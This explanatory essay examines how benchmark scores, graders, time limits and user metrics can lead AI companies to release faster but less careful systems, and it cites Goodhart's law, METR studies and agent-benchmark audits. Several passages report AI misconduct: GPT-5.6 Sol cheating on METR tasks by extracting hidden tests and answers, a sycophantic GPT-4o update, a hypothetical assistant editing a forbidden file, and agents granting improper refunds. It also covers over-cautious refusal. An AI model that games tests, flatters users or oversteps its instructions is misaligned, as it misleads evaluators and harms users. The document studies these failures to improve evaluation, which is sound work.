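# How Test Scores and Usage Metrics Can Put Faster, Less Careful AI Systems into Deployment

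## How one candidate is chosen for release

Before an AI company updates a product, its staff usually have several versions to choose from. They compare them on test scores, automatic checks of finished work, users' ratings and how many people come back. The company then releases the version with the best numbers, sometimes to hundreds of millions of people. These numbers measure speed and visible success fairly well, but they measure much less of whether a system checked its work, admitted doubt or stayed within its instructions. As a result, a company can release the less careful of two versions without anyone wanting to.

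A firm might test two versions of a coding assistant, A and B, on 200 programming tasks, with an automatic check at the end of each. A takes four minutes on a typical task and passes 164 checks. B takes seven minutes and passes 156. B spends the extra time running the project's full set of tests before it reports that it has finished. On 12 tasks with ambiguous instructions, B stops to ask which of two readings the programmer meant. Nobody is there to answer, so the check records 12 failures. A guesses on those tasks and is often right. On a few others, A edits a file it was instructed to leave alone, but the check doesn't cover that file. A is faster and passes more checks, but B might have passed as many as 168 with a person there to answer its questions.

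### The stages of a release

A and B are *candidates*, versions that a company compares for release. Two candidates may be different models, but often they are the same model before and after a change to its settings, software or instructions. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made to its coding assistant in 2026. On 4 March its engineers lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts, from high to medium. On 26 March they altered the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and limits, so that it would clear old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour. On 16 April they added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every conversation, asking for no more than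 25 words between tool uses. Each change was meant to reduce waiting, cost or wordiness, and each passed internal testing. Anthropic had reversed or repaired all three by 20 April, after weeks of complaints that the assistant had got worse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the clearest public account of how a company makes such choices. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, published it on 2 May 2025, days after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model that had flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on how companies train language models, wrote in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that the review steps it describes are standard practice and the ones he would have listed himself.

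Much of the choosing happens before formal review begins. For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combined them into a single model, which went into review.

Offline evaluations come first. Staff test the model on stored sets of questions, without any real users. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company wrote that it treats the results as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". Experts inside the company then do spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They spend time with the model and form an impression of it, to catch what automated tests and user experiments miss.

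Safety evaluations come next. Some are release gates, meaning that a candidate that fails one is not released, whatever its other scores. In May 2025, OpenAI's gates dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers in high-stakes conversations, such as those about suicide or health, and tested whether its most advanced models would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its evaluations of hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception were the closest to what a user would call tests of carefulness, but it used them more to track progress over time than to block a launch.

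A candidate that passes goes to a small A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred when they saw both, and patterns of use. The rollout to everyone follows. For the April 2025 update, this took two days, and staff kept watching user feedback and internal signals afterwards. OpenAI later returned to the earlier version, which took about another 24 hours to complete.

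Lambert estimates that such a process yields hundreds of signals before a release. Nearly all of them are numbers, but the experts' impressions are not, and he thinks researchers and engineers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut check. This is one observer's judgement of his own profession, but it fits OpenAI's account of its decision, in which some testers said the model felt slightly off and the company launched it based on the figures.

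### What the choosers want and what they can measure

The *target* is what the people choosing want from the product. For a coding assistant, it might be correct code that does what the programmer meant and breaks nothing else. A *proxy metric* is a measurable stand-in for the target, such as the share of automatic checks passed or the share of users who return within a week. People use a proxy because it usually rises with the target, but the two diverge in particular places, such as the 12 unanswered questions in the case of A and B.

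A *careful* system checks its work, abstains or asks when it is unsure, and stays within its instructions. It is often slower as a by-product of these habits.

Testers can look for evidence of how careful an assistant is. They can check the log of a coding session to see whether the assistant ran the tests before claiming that they passed, and whether it opened the files it described. They can also set tasks with a missing fact, where the assistant should ask for it, or questions with no findable answer, where it should admit that it can't find one. Other tasks can include a limit, such as leaving a folder alone or spending no money, to test whether the assistant respects it when breaking it would be quicker. After release, testers can also look at code that programmers later undo or repair, though this evidence arrives late.

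All of these readings need some judgement. An assistant can run a test that could never have failed, or ask a question whose answer is in the next file. Skilled people have to spend time deciding whether a check could have caught an error and whether a question was worth the interruption. This is probably a large part of why automatic metrics don't measure care.

### Goodhart's law

Economists had trouble with proxies long before AI companies did. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many of them adopted the growth of a monetary aggregate, a measure of the money in the economy, as an intermediate goal. Charles Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country picked the aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships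 had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen.

Goodhart, later chief adviser to the Bank of England, presented the point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his paper, on British monetary management, as the first to mention what became Goodhart's law.

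The better-known version of the law came more than twenty years later. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a study of the spread of audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in a passage on examination results that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (page cited in Parker, *Goodhart's Law*). McIntyre (2000) points out that she was following the work of Keith Hoskin. Her "target" is the number that people try to hit. In AI release decisions, that number is called the proxy metric, and "target" means the goal behind it, such as control of inflation for central banks. In those terms, the law is that a measure becomes a worse guide to the target once people use it to make choices.

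Goodhart gave two reasons for this. People whose behaviour is being controlled have an incentive to change it to meet the target, and the authorities who set the target like to show success, so they may ignore manipulation they see. Similar incentives exist in a company where a team's standing depends on a benchmark score. Goodhart did not dwell on the role of luck. Each bank chose the aggregate with the best record so far, and the best record among several is usually partly due to luck, so some disappointment was to be expected even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

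Goodhart's law is a reason to look for a gap between proxy and target in each case, but the size of the gap has to be established with evidence. Goodhart himself called the law "a humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. It does not predict how fast or how much a measure will decay, and many measures stay useful for years while people use them to make choices.

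### Training on a metric and selecting by it

A metric can cause harm through training or through selection, and discussions of AI often conflate the two. Training on a metric changes the system. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely, repeating this cycle many times. Selecting by a metric determines which candidate reaches the public without changing any of them. Assistant A was already editing forbidden files before anyone drew up a scoreboard, and the scoreboard led to its release to users.

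Training and selection can go wrong in different ways. Training can produce behaviour that no earlier version had, because it reinforces whatever raises the reward. Lambert claims that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimise the simplest one, though this is better read as a practitioner's rule of thumb than as a theorem. Selection can only pass on behaviour that some candidate already has. Its effect is weaker than training's when there are two or three candidates, and grows with their number. A faulty reward may mean training the model again, while a faulty selection can be corrected by bringing back the other candidate, provided that somebody notices. Anthropic did this when it restored high effort on 7 April.

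Companies use metrics both to train models and to choose which one to release, and sometimes they use the same metrics for both. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then counted the same kind of ratings in the A/B test before release. A model trained to earn approval tends to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better, so OpenAI learned less from the test than it would have from an independent measure.

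Selection can also resemble training if people repeat it often enough. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, on writing system prompts: "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them." Suppose an engineer tests fifty prompts, keeps the best, writes fifty variations of it and tests those. The model's weights haven't changed, but the tests have shaped the product's behaviour, including any habits that raise test scores without benefiting anyone.

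### What speed is worth

Speed is part of the target too. A seven-minute wait for a one-line correction wastes the programmer's time and the money of whoever pays for the computing. At high effort, Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that its interface appeared frozen, and it used up customers' allowances faster. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Based on those results, switching the default to medium was reasonable. But users who had tried the new default told Anthropic that they preferred to start with the higher setting and turn it down themselves for simple jobs.

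ChatGPT's users seem to have leaned the other way. OpenAI had built a router that sent harder questions to slower reasoning models. Four months after launching it, the company removed it for free users and those on the five-dollar plan, and gave them the fastest model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which summarises a WIRED report. An unnamed source said the router had hurt the number of daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI said feedback from these users showed that they preferred the standard chat. This evidence is thin, because it comes from a single unnamed source and a company that also saved money by the change, since the router had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under one percent to seven. Still, somebody with a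 casual question probably does not want to wait several minutes, and the quick answer may well be the better product for them.

Slowness is not a reason to trust a system either, and heavy use of computing is not a reliable sign of diligence. A change that Anthropic made on 26 March caused its assistant to use more computing while working less carefully. A bug made the harness discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, when it should have done so once. The assistant kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The bug also defeated the caching that normally makes successive requests cheaper and faster, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits early.

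A company that distrusts numbers still has to rely on proxies, because it is trying to predict how well the system will work after release, for people it has never met, and some mistakes will surface months later. Expert spot checks are also a proxy, with a small sample and unusual users. Lambert observes that many people in leading laboratories work with specially crafted prompts or model versions that the average user does not have. Anthropic found a similar problem among its own staff and promised that more of them would use the exact public build of Claude Code. Every proxy makes errors, and it matters a great deal whether those errors cancel out or favor one candidate. In the case of A and B, the errors favored A, because the check marked a sensible question as a failure and let a forbidden edit pass.

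## Deciding what counts as a success

A grader reduces an attempt at a task to a score, often just a pass or a fail. Whoever writes the grading rule decides which tests a piece of code must pass, whether "I don't know" earns any credit, and whether a correct answer counts if the system cheated to get it. These decisions can put a careful system at a disadvantage before anyone compares scores.

### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

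The best evidence comes from software, where automatic tests and human reviewers can judge the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A system reads a problem report and writes a change to the code, and the grader runs tests on it. In the actual projects, a change also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in March 2026 of how much these two standards differ.

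METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written, and decided whether to accept each one or ask for more work. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each change. The main analysis used changes that had passed the automated grader, and METR assumed that maintainers would have turned down those that failed. A small check supported this assumption. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems, and the grader had rejected a valid change for only one of them.

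Reviewers are inconsistent, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. To measure the inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. This time, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted on 34% of problems got an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points before it. Even after allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

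They also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which METR classed as poor code quality. Some fixed the reported problem but broke other code. In others, the fix did not work. The automated grader had passed all of these changes. Only some of these faults show a lack of care. Poor style takes up some of the maintainer's time, but a system that breaks other code or submits a fix that fails has not checked its work well enough.

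A company choosing between models can tolerate a large gap between the automated grader's verdicts and the maintainers' if the gap is the same for every model. If maintainers rejected half of each model's passing changes, the grader would still rank the models correctly. METR's results suggest that the gap varied. Claude Opus 4 passed the grader on 60 problems and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the share of problems that ended in an accepted change hardly rose, because much of the improvement came from changes that passed the tests but had poor code quality. METR also converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time.

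| Model | Time horizon by automated grader | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures, but GPT-5 fell from second place to joint last. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the fitted curve extrapolates beyond the data. It endorses only the overall finding that the automated grader gives much longer horizons. The change in ranking is therefore only suggestive, though it is consistent with METR's remark that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

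METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old changes written by humans. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current systems. Some evidence suggested that automated scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but this depended on which models the analysis included. METR wants forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence, and does not call them useless or tell people to stop comparing models with them.

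### Guessing and abstaining

The scoring rule on a test of factual questions can favour the less careful system. Suppose two systems each know 60 of 100 answers. One guesses at the remaining 40 and gets 10 right, while the other abstains on all 40. If the grader counts only right answers, the guesser wins by 70 to 60. If the grader also deducts a point for every error, the same answers give the guesser 40, because it got 30 wrong, and the abstaining system still scores 60.

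Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out when a guess is worth making. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right. A right answer earns 1 point, an error costs *c* points and an abstention earns 0. The expected score from guessing is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. The paper sets the cost of an error at *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a level of confidence that the test designer chooses. Guessing beats abstaining when

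*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0.

Multiplying through by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The −*pt* on each side cancels, leaving *p* > *t*. To score well, a system should therefore answer only when its confidence is above *t*. If errors carry no penalty, *t* is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. In the example, a quarter of the guesser's guesses were right, so at *t* = 0.25 guessing should score the same on average as not answering.

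| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Guessing system | Abstaining system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On this test, o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two points, but it also gave 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Deducting even a twentieth of a point per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. This comparison is looser than the invented one because the two models may not know the same facts.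 It also comes from a company showing its newer model in a good light.

Extra thinking can lead a system to abstain. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-mini and o1-preview, two models designed to spend longer thinking, declined to answer more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models may have used the extra reasoning to identify questions they couldn't answer. If so, a rule that counts only right answers leaves out one benefit of the extra thinking.

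SimpleQA at least records abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Nine graded each answer, or each part of one, as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They argue that adding another test for false statements would do little good while so many well-known tests reward guessing.

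The same incentive affects agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a database task in the benchmark AgentBench, where the grader compares the final contents of the database with a reference copy. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that looks it up, and an agent that stops to ask may get no credit. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) mentions earlier work by Liu and Zhongyi Han on a benchmark of conversations with tool use, where the scorer skips the turn on which the agent should ask a question.

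### Unequal failures with the same score

The penalty in the formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true for an agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks for agents that use the web give the same score of zero to an agent that abstains and one that leaks a user's credit card number while attempting the task. The first user has lost some time, while the second may lose money. When the researchers read logs of agents at work, they found some taking harmful actions, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. A pass rate also treats as equal the two coding failures described in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), where one agent fails because of a small syntax error and another fails by deleting an entire branch of the project's history.

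A company comparing two agents on such a benchmark could see identical scores and pick the cheaper or faster one. It could not tell that one agent's failures were harmless pauses and the other's were accidents.

Passes can be just as misleading. τ-bench is a customer-service benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and follows a company's policy. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on it, more than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Liu's study of the airline version found that in some tasks the reference solution only reads the database, and the grader passes any attempt that leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never looks at the policy therefore gets the same pass as one that checks it and correctly refuses a change. Because this scoring rewards inactivity on one task and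 penalizes a sensible question on another, a high score is poor evidence of whether the agent was careful.

A zero can also mean that nobody graded the attempt. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on the airline benchmark with two harnesses, one written for the benchmark and one general-purpose. The general harness scored 13 points lower on tasks that involve the database. Liu found that the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and that the general harness often exited after its last message without triggering that ending. The grader had graded 98% of the specialised harness's attempts but only 51% of the general one's, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu later graded those attempts under the benchmark's own rule, the general harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the two harnesses tied.

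Most of the gain came from read-only tasks that an idle agent would also pass. But the general harness's score also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that required a change to the database, and the logs recorded the agent making the required change in each newly passed attempt. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the fault within five weeks and added a warning, but the old numbers are still there.

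### Cheating as failure or success

Cheating raises a different problem, because the result can be correct while the method breaks the rules of the task. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set has over 100 tasks, each of which takes a person between a few minutes and a day.

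METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

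METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure. This gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems.

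The usual rule is the sensible one for choosing a candidate, since it keeps a system from winning by breaking the rules. But it depends on catching the cheating, and it can't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. METR adds that a model's rate of cheating also depends on the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks. The score also doesn't show a buyer how often the model cheated. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, yet METR had caught Sol cheating more often. A company should see the rate of cheating next to the score, because it is paying partly for a system that stays within instructions.

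### Penalties and over-cautious systems

The simplest fix is to subtract points for wrong answers. Human exams have long done this, and Kalai and colleagues cite several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. They propose adding penalties to the benchmarks that companies already compete on and stating the threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A system can then decline to answer when it is unsure and an error would lose 9 points, or guess when errors carry no penalty. If the instructions omit the penalty, the score depends partly on whether the system's usual readiness to guess happens to suit it.

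Someone still has to choose the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues accept that it would ideally reflect the harm an error does, but that this is impractical because harm varies with the question, the product and its users. A wrong restaurant recommendation and a wrong drug dose would need very different values of *t*. With a single penalty, a harmless failure also scores the same as a leaked card number, unless the grader has a category for harm.

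High penalties can make excessive caution look good. A third system in the earlier example might know the same 60 answers but withhold 20 of them because it isn't quite sure. It would score 40 at every penalty, tying with the guesser when each error loses one point and leading by 240 when each error loses nine. Its users would lose a third of the answers it could have given them. Kapoor and colleagues saw such caution on the benchmark AssistantBench, where agents were instructed not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, found the information they needed but declined to answer because they weren't sure it was enough.

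The same benchmark also shows how a penalty for wrong answers could punish a system for honestly abstaining. Its instructions called for a blank answer when an agent couldn't find the information, while the harness called for some answer along with a separate mark for failure. Some models wrote an explanation of why they were abstaining, and the grader marked it as a wrong answer. Such an explanation scores the same as a blank when only right answers count, but it would receive a negative score under a penalty.

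Researchers have good tests for systems that refuse too much, such as OR-Bench and XSTest, which use harmless requests that models tend to turn down. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that there is no equally systematic measure of agents that go ahead when they should have stopped. They would label a pause as justified in three situations: the tool needs information that the user hasn't supplied, the agent can't confirm the state of the system it is changing, or nobody has approved a step with serious consequences. For example, if a user writes "give Sarah a bonus", a payroll agent needs to know which Sarah and how much.

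They also built a guard that stops an agent at such points and tested it on 144 scenarios with seven families of models. It blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions, while usability on authorised tasks ranged from 75% to 92%. They call this evaluation preliminary, but it gives some idea of how much caution reduces usability, since even at the upper end the guard interfered with some legitimate work. A fair comparison would report both numbers for each candidate, along with its right answers, errors and abstentions, and let people who know what the product is for decide how to weigh them.

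Changing a scoring rule also creates an administrative problem, because old and new scores are no longer comparable. Liu rescored old attempts on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The maintainers had announced a correction to the grading of its banking tasks, and applying it moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to joint fifth among 17 submissions. For four files of telecom tasks, the rescoring software did not recognise how the tests had been run, and scores fell by 59 to 82 points without any error message.

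### Human review of a sample

People can judge things that no penalty covers, such as whether a project's maintainers would welcome a change, but they are expensive. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, plus a bonus when their peers rated the reviews highly, and the reviews covered only a fifth of one benchmark. Without the 47 human-written changes as a baseline, METR would have blamed the models for the reviewers' inconsistency. Any company that copies the method needs a similar baseline, which adds more changes to review.

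Reviewing only the passes will miss careful work that the grader rejected. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks for web and desktop agents had marked as failed, and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of cases, the agent had done the task but the grader failed to detect it. One such agent correctly listed five book recommendations and still received a fail. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken, as with a question about the battery level of a machine that had no battery data. The team found 5 wrong verdicts among 23 from WebArena and none among 24 from WorkArena.

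Dong and colleagues saved human effort by having two language models from different companies judge every attempt first. The models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure on 74 of the 150 attempts. Two groups of people, working separately and without seeing the models' judgements, then reviewed those 74 and a sample of 30 on which the models had agreed. The team accepted the models' shared judgement on the remaining 46. This is a reasonable way to use limited time, but people still had to review more than two thirds of the attempts. The study included no passes, so it can't show how many passes were undeserved.

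A company with two candidates can start by reviewing the tasks that one passed and the other failed. In the earlier case of assistants A and B, a reviewer reading B's failures would soon have found 12 sensible questions among them. A's edits to a forbidden file would have been harder to find, because some may have been on tasks that both assistants passed. A reviewer therefore also needs a random sample of the tasks that both passed, and a record of what each assistant did.

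### Reading the logs

An agent's log records its instructions, its actions, the results and often its reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can trust an agent's score without examining logs, and they examined logs from 13 models on the airline version of τ-bench. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where more capable agents did relatively worse. They had language models assess the logs, then checked each flagged task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official solutions that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. After they dropped these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

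A faulty policy task can penalize careful agents, because an agent that follows the policy fails when the official solution breaks it. But careful agents don't always do badly on these benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to read 1,634 logs from three benchmarks. Agents that took explicit steps to verify their results, by writing tests or comparing sources, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and an agent may have more opportunity to verify when a task is going well. On two of the benchmarks, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks, so the grading there did penalize some carelessness.

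Logs are most useful when two candidates have similar scores. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 of the sound airline tasks, in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the rules, and counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same benchmark score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few to establish the exact ratio, but a difference of that size would matter to an airline choosing between the two.

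Kirgis and colleagues argue that people would need to read logs even with better benchmarks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut that an agent will find. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour supports this. Results alone may be enough to judge a finished piece of work, but a company runs a benchmark to predict what a system will do on future jobs, and a success that depended on a lucky shortcut is weak evidence of that.

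Cost is the more serious objection. A single log can run to a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a language model may have to read it several times while the researchers refine their questions. People then have to check a sample of its judgements. Kirgis and colleagues believe that analysing logs still gives more information for the money than running extra tests. They also argue that recognising a behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. That is plausible for something definite, such as whether an agent deleted a file, but less convincing for subtler judgements, because Dong and colleagues' two models often disagreed about what had gone wrong.

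Even the logs may be wrong about what an agent did. To decide whether an agent has succeeded on the airline benchmark, the grader carries out the correct solution in the same software environment, which adds those steps to the record of the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed it carrying out the complete correct solution. Anyone checking those records for diligence would have credited the agent with the grader's work. Liu recommends labelling each recorded action with who took it and reporting, next to each score, the share of attempts that the grader judged.

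## Setting the time, cost and tools for a fair comparison

Even a perfect grader can only judge what an agent hands in. Whoever runs the test also sets the agent's time limit, step limit, budget and tools. An agent that checks its work usually needs more time and more steps, so under a tight limit it can lose to an agent it would otherwise beat.

### How a time limit can reverse a ranking

Suppose a fast agent always finishes within the time limit and succeeds in 55% of its runs. A careful agent succeeds in 75% of the runs it finishes, but the limit cuts off 30% of its runs, and the grader counts those as failures. It therefore scores 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, below the fast agent. Under a longer limit that cuts off only 5% of its runs, the same careful agent scores 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71%, and ranks first. It falls behind the fast agent when the limit cuts off more than about 27% of its runs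 (1 − 55/75 ≈ 0.267).

The example assumes that the careful agent succeeds in 75% of finished runs under either limit. In practice, the unfinished runs are probably on harder tasks, so extra time would help somewhat less than it does in the example.

A deadline can do much more damage. *JevSpawn* (2026) tested an agent on the number puzzle 2048 with and without a 300-second limit. Without the limit, its average score rose from 315 with up to 36 rounds to 1,102 with up to 108. With the limit, 85% of the 108-round runs timed out and scored zero, and the average fell to 125. The longest run without a deadline took 623 seconds, so an eleven-minute limit would not have cut off any of them. The agent used the extra rounds to make more moves, not to check its work, so this is evidence about deadlines rather than care.

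Most tests lose fewer runs than that, but they may lose them unevenly. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, reports that the time limit stopped 12.6% of a larger model's runs in one setting and 8.7% in another, against 0.3% of a smaller model's. The models ran on different machines, so these figures don't compare their speed. But speed alone could save at most 0.3% of the smaller model's runs from the time limit, whereas it could matter for the larger model. One modified version of the larger agent finished sooner than the reference version because it wrote no summaries of its earlier work.

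Drawing on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kirgis and colleagues similarly warn that if most failures are interrupted runs, small gains in efficiency may produce large differences in accuracy. They don't report how often this is the case. In some cybersecurity tests they cite, scores kept rising as agents used more tokens, up to 50 million, so a lower cap would have understated what the agents could do.

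### Steps, seconds and unfinished work

Some tests limit steps instead of time. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), every model had 250 steps, each made up of one action by the model and the tool's reply. Under such a limit, an agent can think for a long time before each action without using extra steps, but an agent that runs a test after every edit uses two steps where a less careful one uses one. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an agent that uses extra steps for checking risks running out and getting no credit, though they do not measure how often this happens.

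A time limit penalises long thinking, but it also penalises delays that the agent didn't cause. Kapoor and colleagues left speed out of their leaderboard because they had run many agents at once, and the model providers' rate limits could have slowed some of them in ways that a normal user would not experience.

Testers also have to decide how to score unfinished or late work. Pinchuk (2026), in *TML-bench*, gave ten models 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to make statistical predictions from tables of data. The harness marked a run that went over its limit as a timeout, even if the agent had already produced a usable file. But the main ranking used the median of each model's first five successful runs. Timeouts therefore lowered a model's success rate, which Pinchuk reported separately, but not its rank. This is like ranking the careful agent in the example above by its 75% instead of its 52.5%,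 when a buyer needs both figures.

On one of Pinchuk's tasks, predicting which customers would leave a bank, a different agent scored highest when agents had 1,200 seconds instead of 240. This is weak evidence that the extra time changed the ranking, because the two winning scores differed by about 0.001 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the agents with 1,200 seconds also had different instructions.

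Recording why each run failed helps a company distinguish a candidate that needed more time from one that was heading for a wrong answer anyway. The rubric in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) labels timeouts separately from wrong answers, and gives a run both labels if its partial work was also wrong. Signs of a timeout include a run that ended within about 5% of its time limit and a last message announcing an action that never followed.

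### Fourteen models on long engineering tasks

The most detailed evidence on time limits comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks written by specialists. The tasks include speeding up a database, designing a small electric aircraft, training a language model to solve chess puzzles and working out where a series of earthquakes began. Each has a time limit of 4 to 18 hours. An agent scores 0% if it does no better than the baseline, usually the solution it started with, and 100% if it reaches an estimate of the best achievable result. There is no pass mark, so the agent has to decide for itself when to stop.

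The researchers ran 14 models eight times on every task, for a total of 2,912 runs. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average of 54.6%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 41.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 41.2%. The 95% confidence interval for Fable's lead over Astra is 3.7 to 17.1 points. Astra, Opus and Sol are too close to rank.

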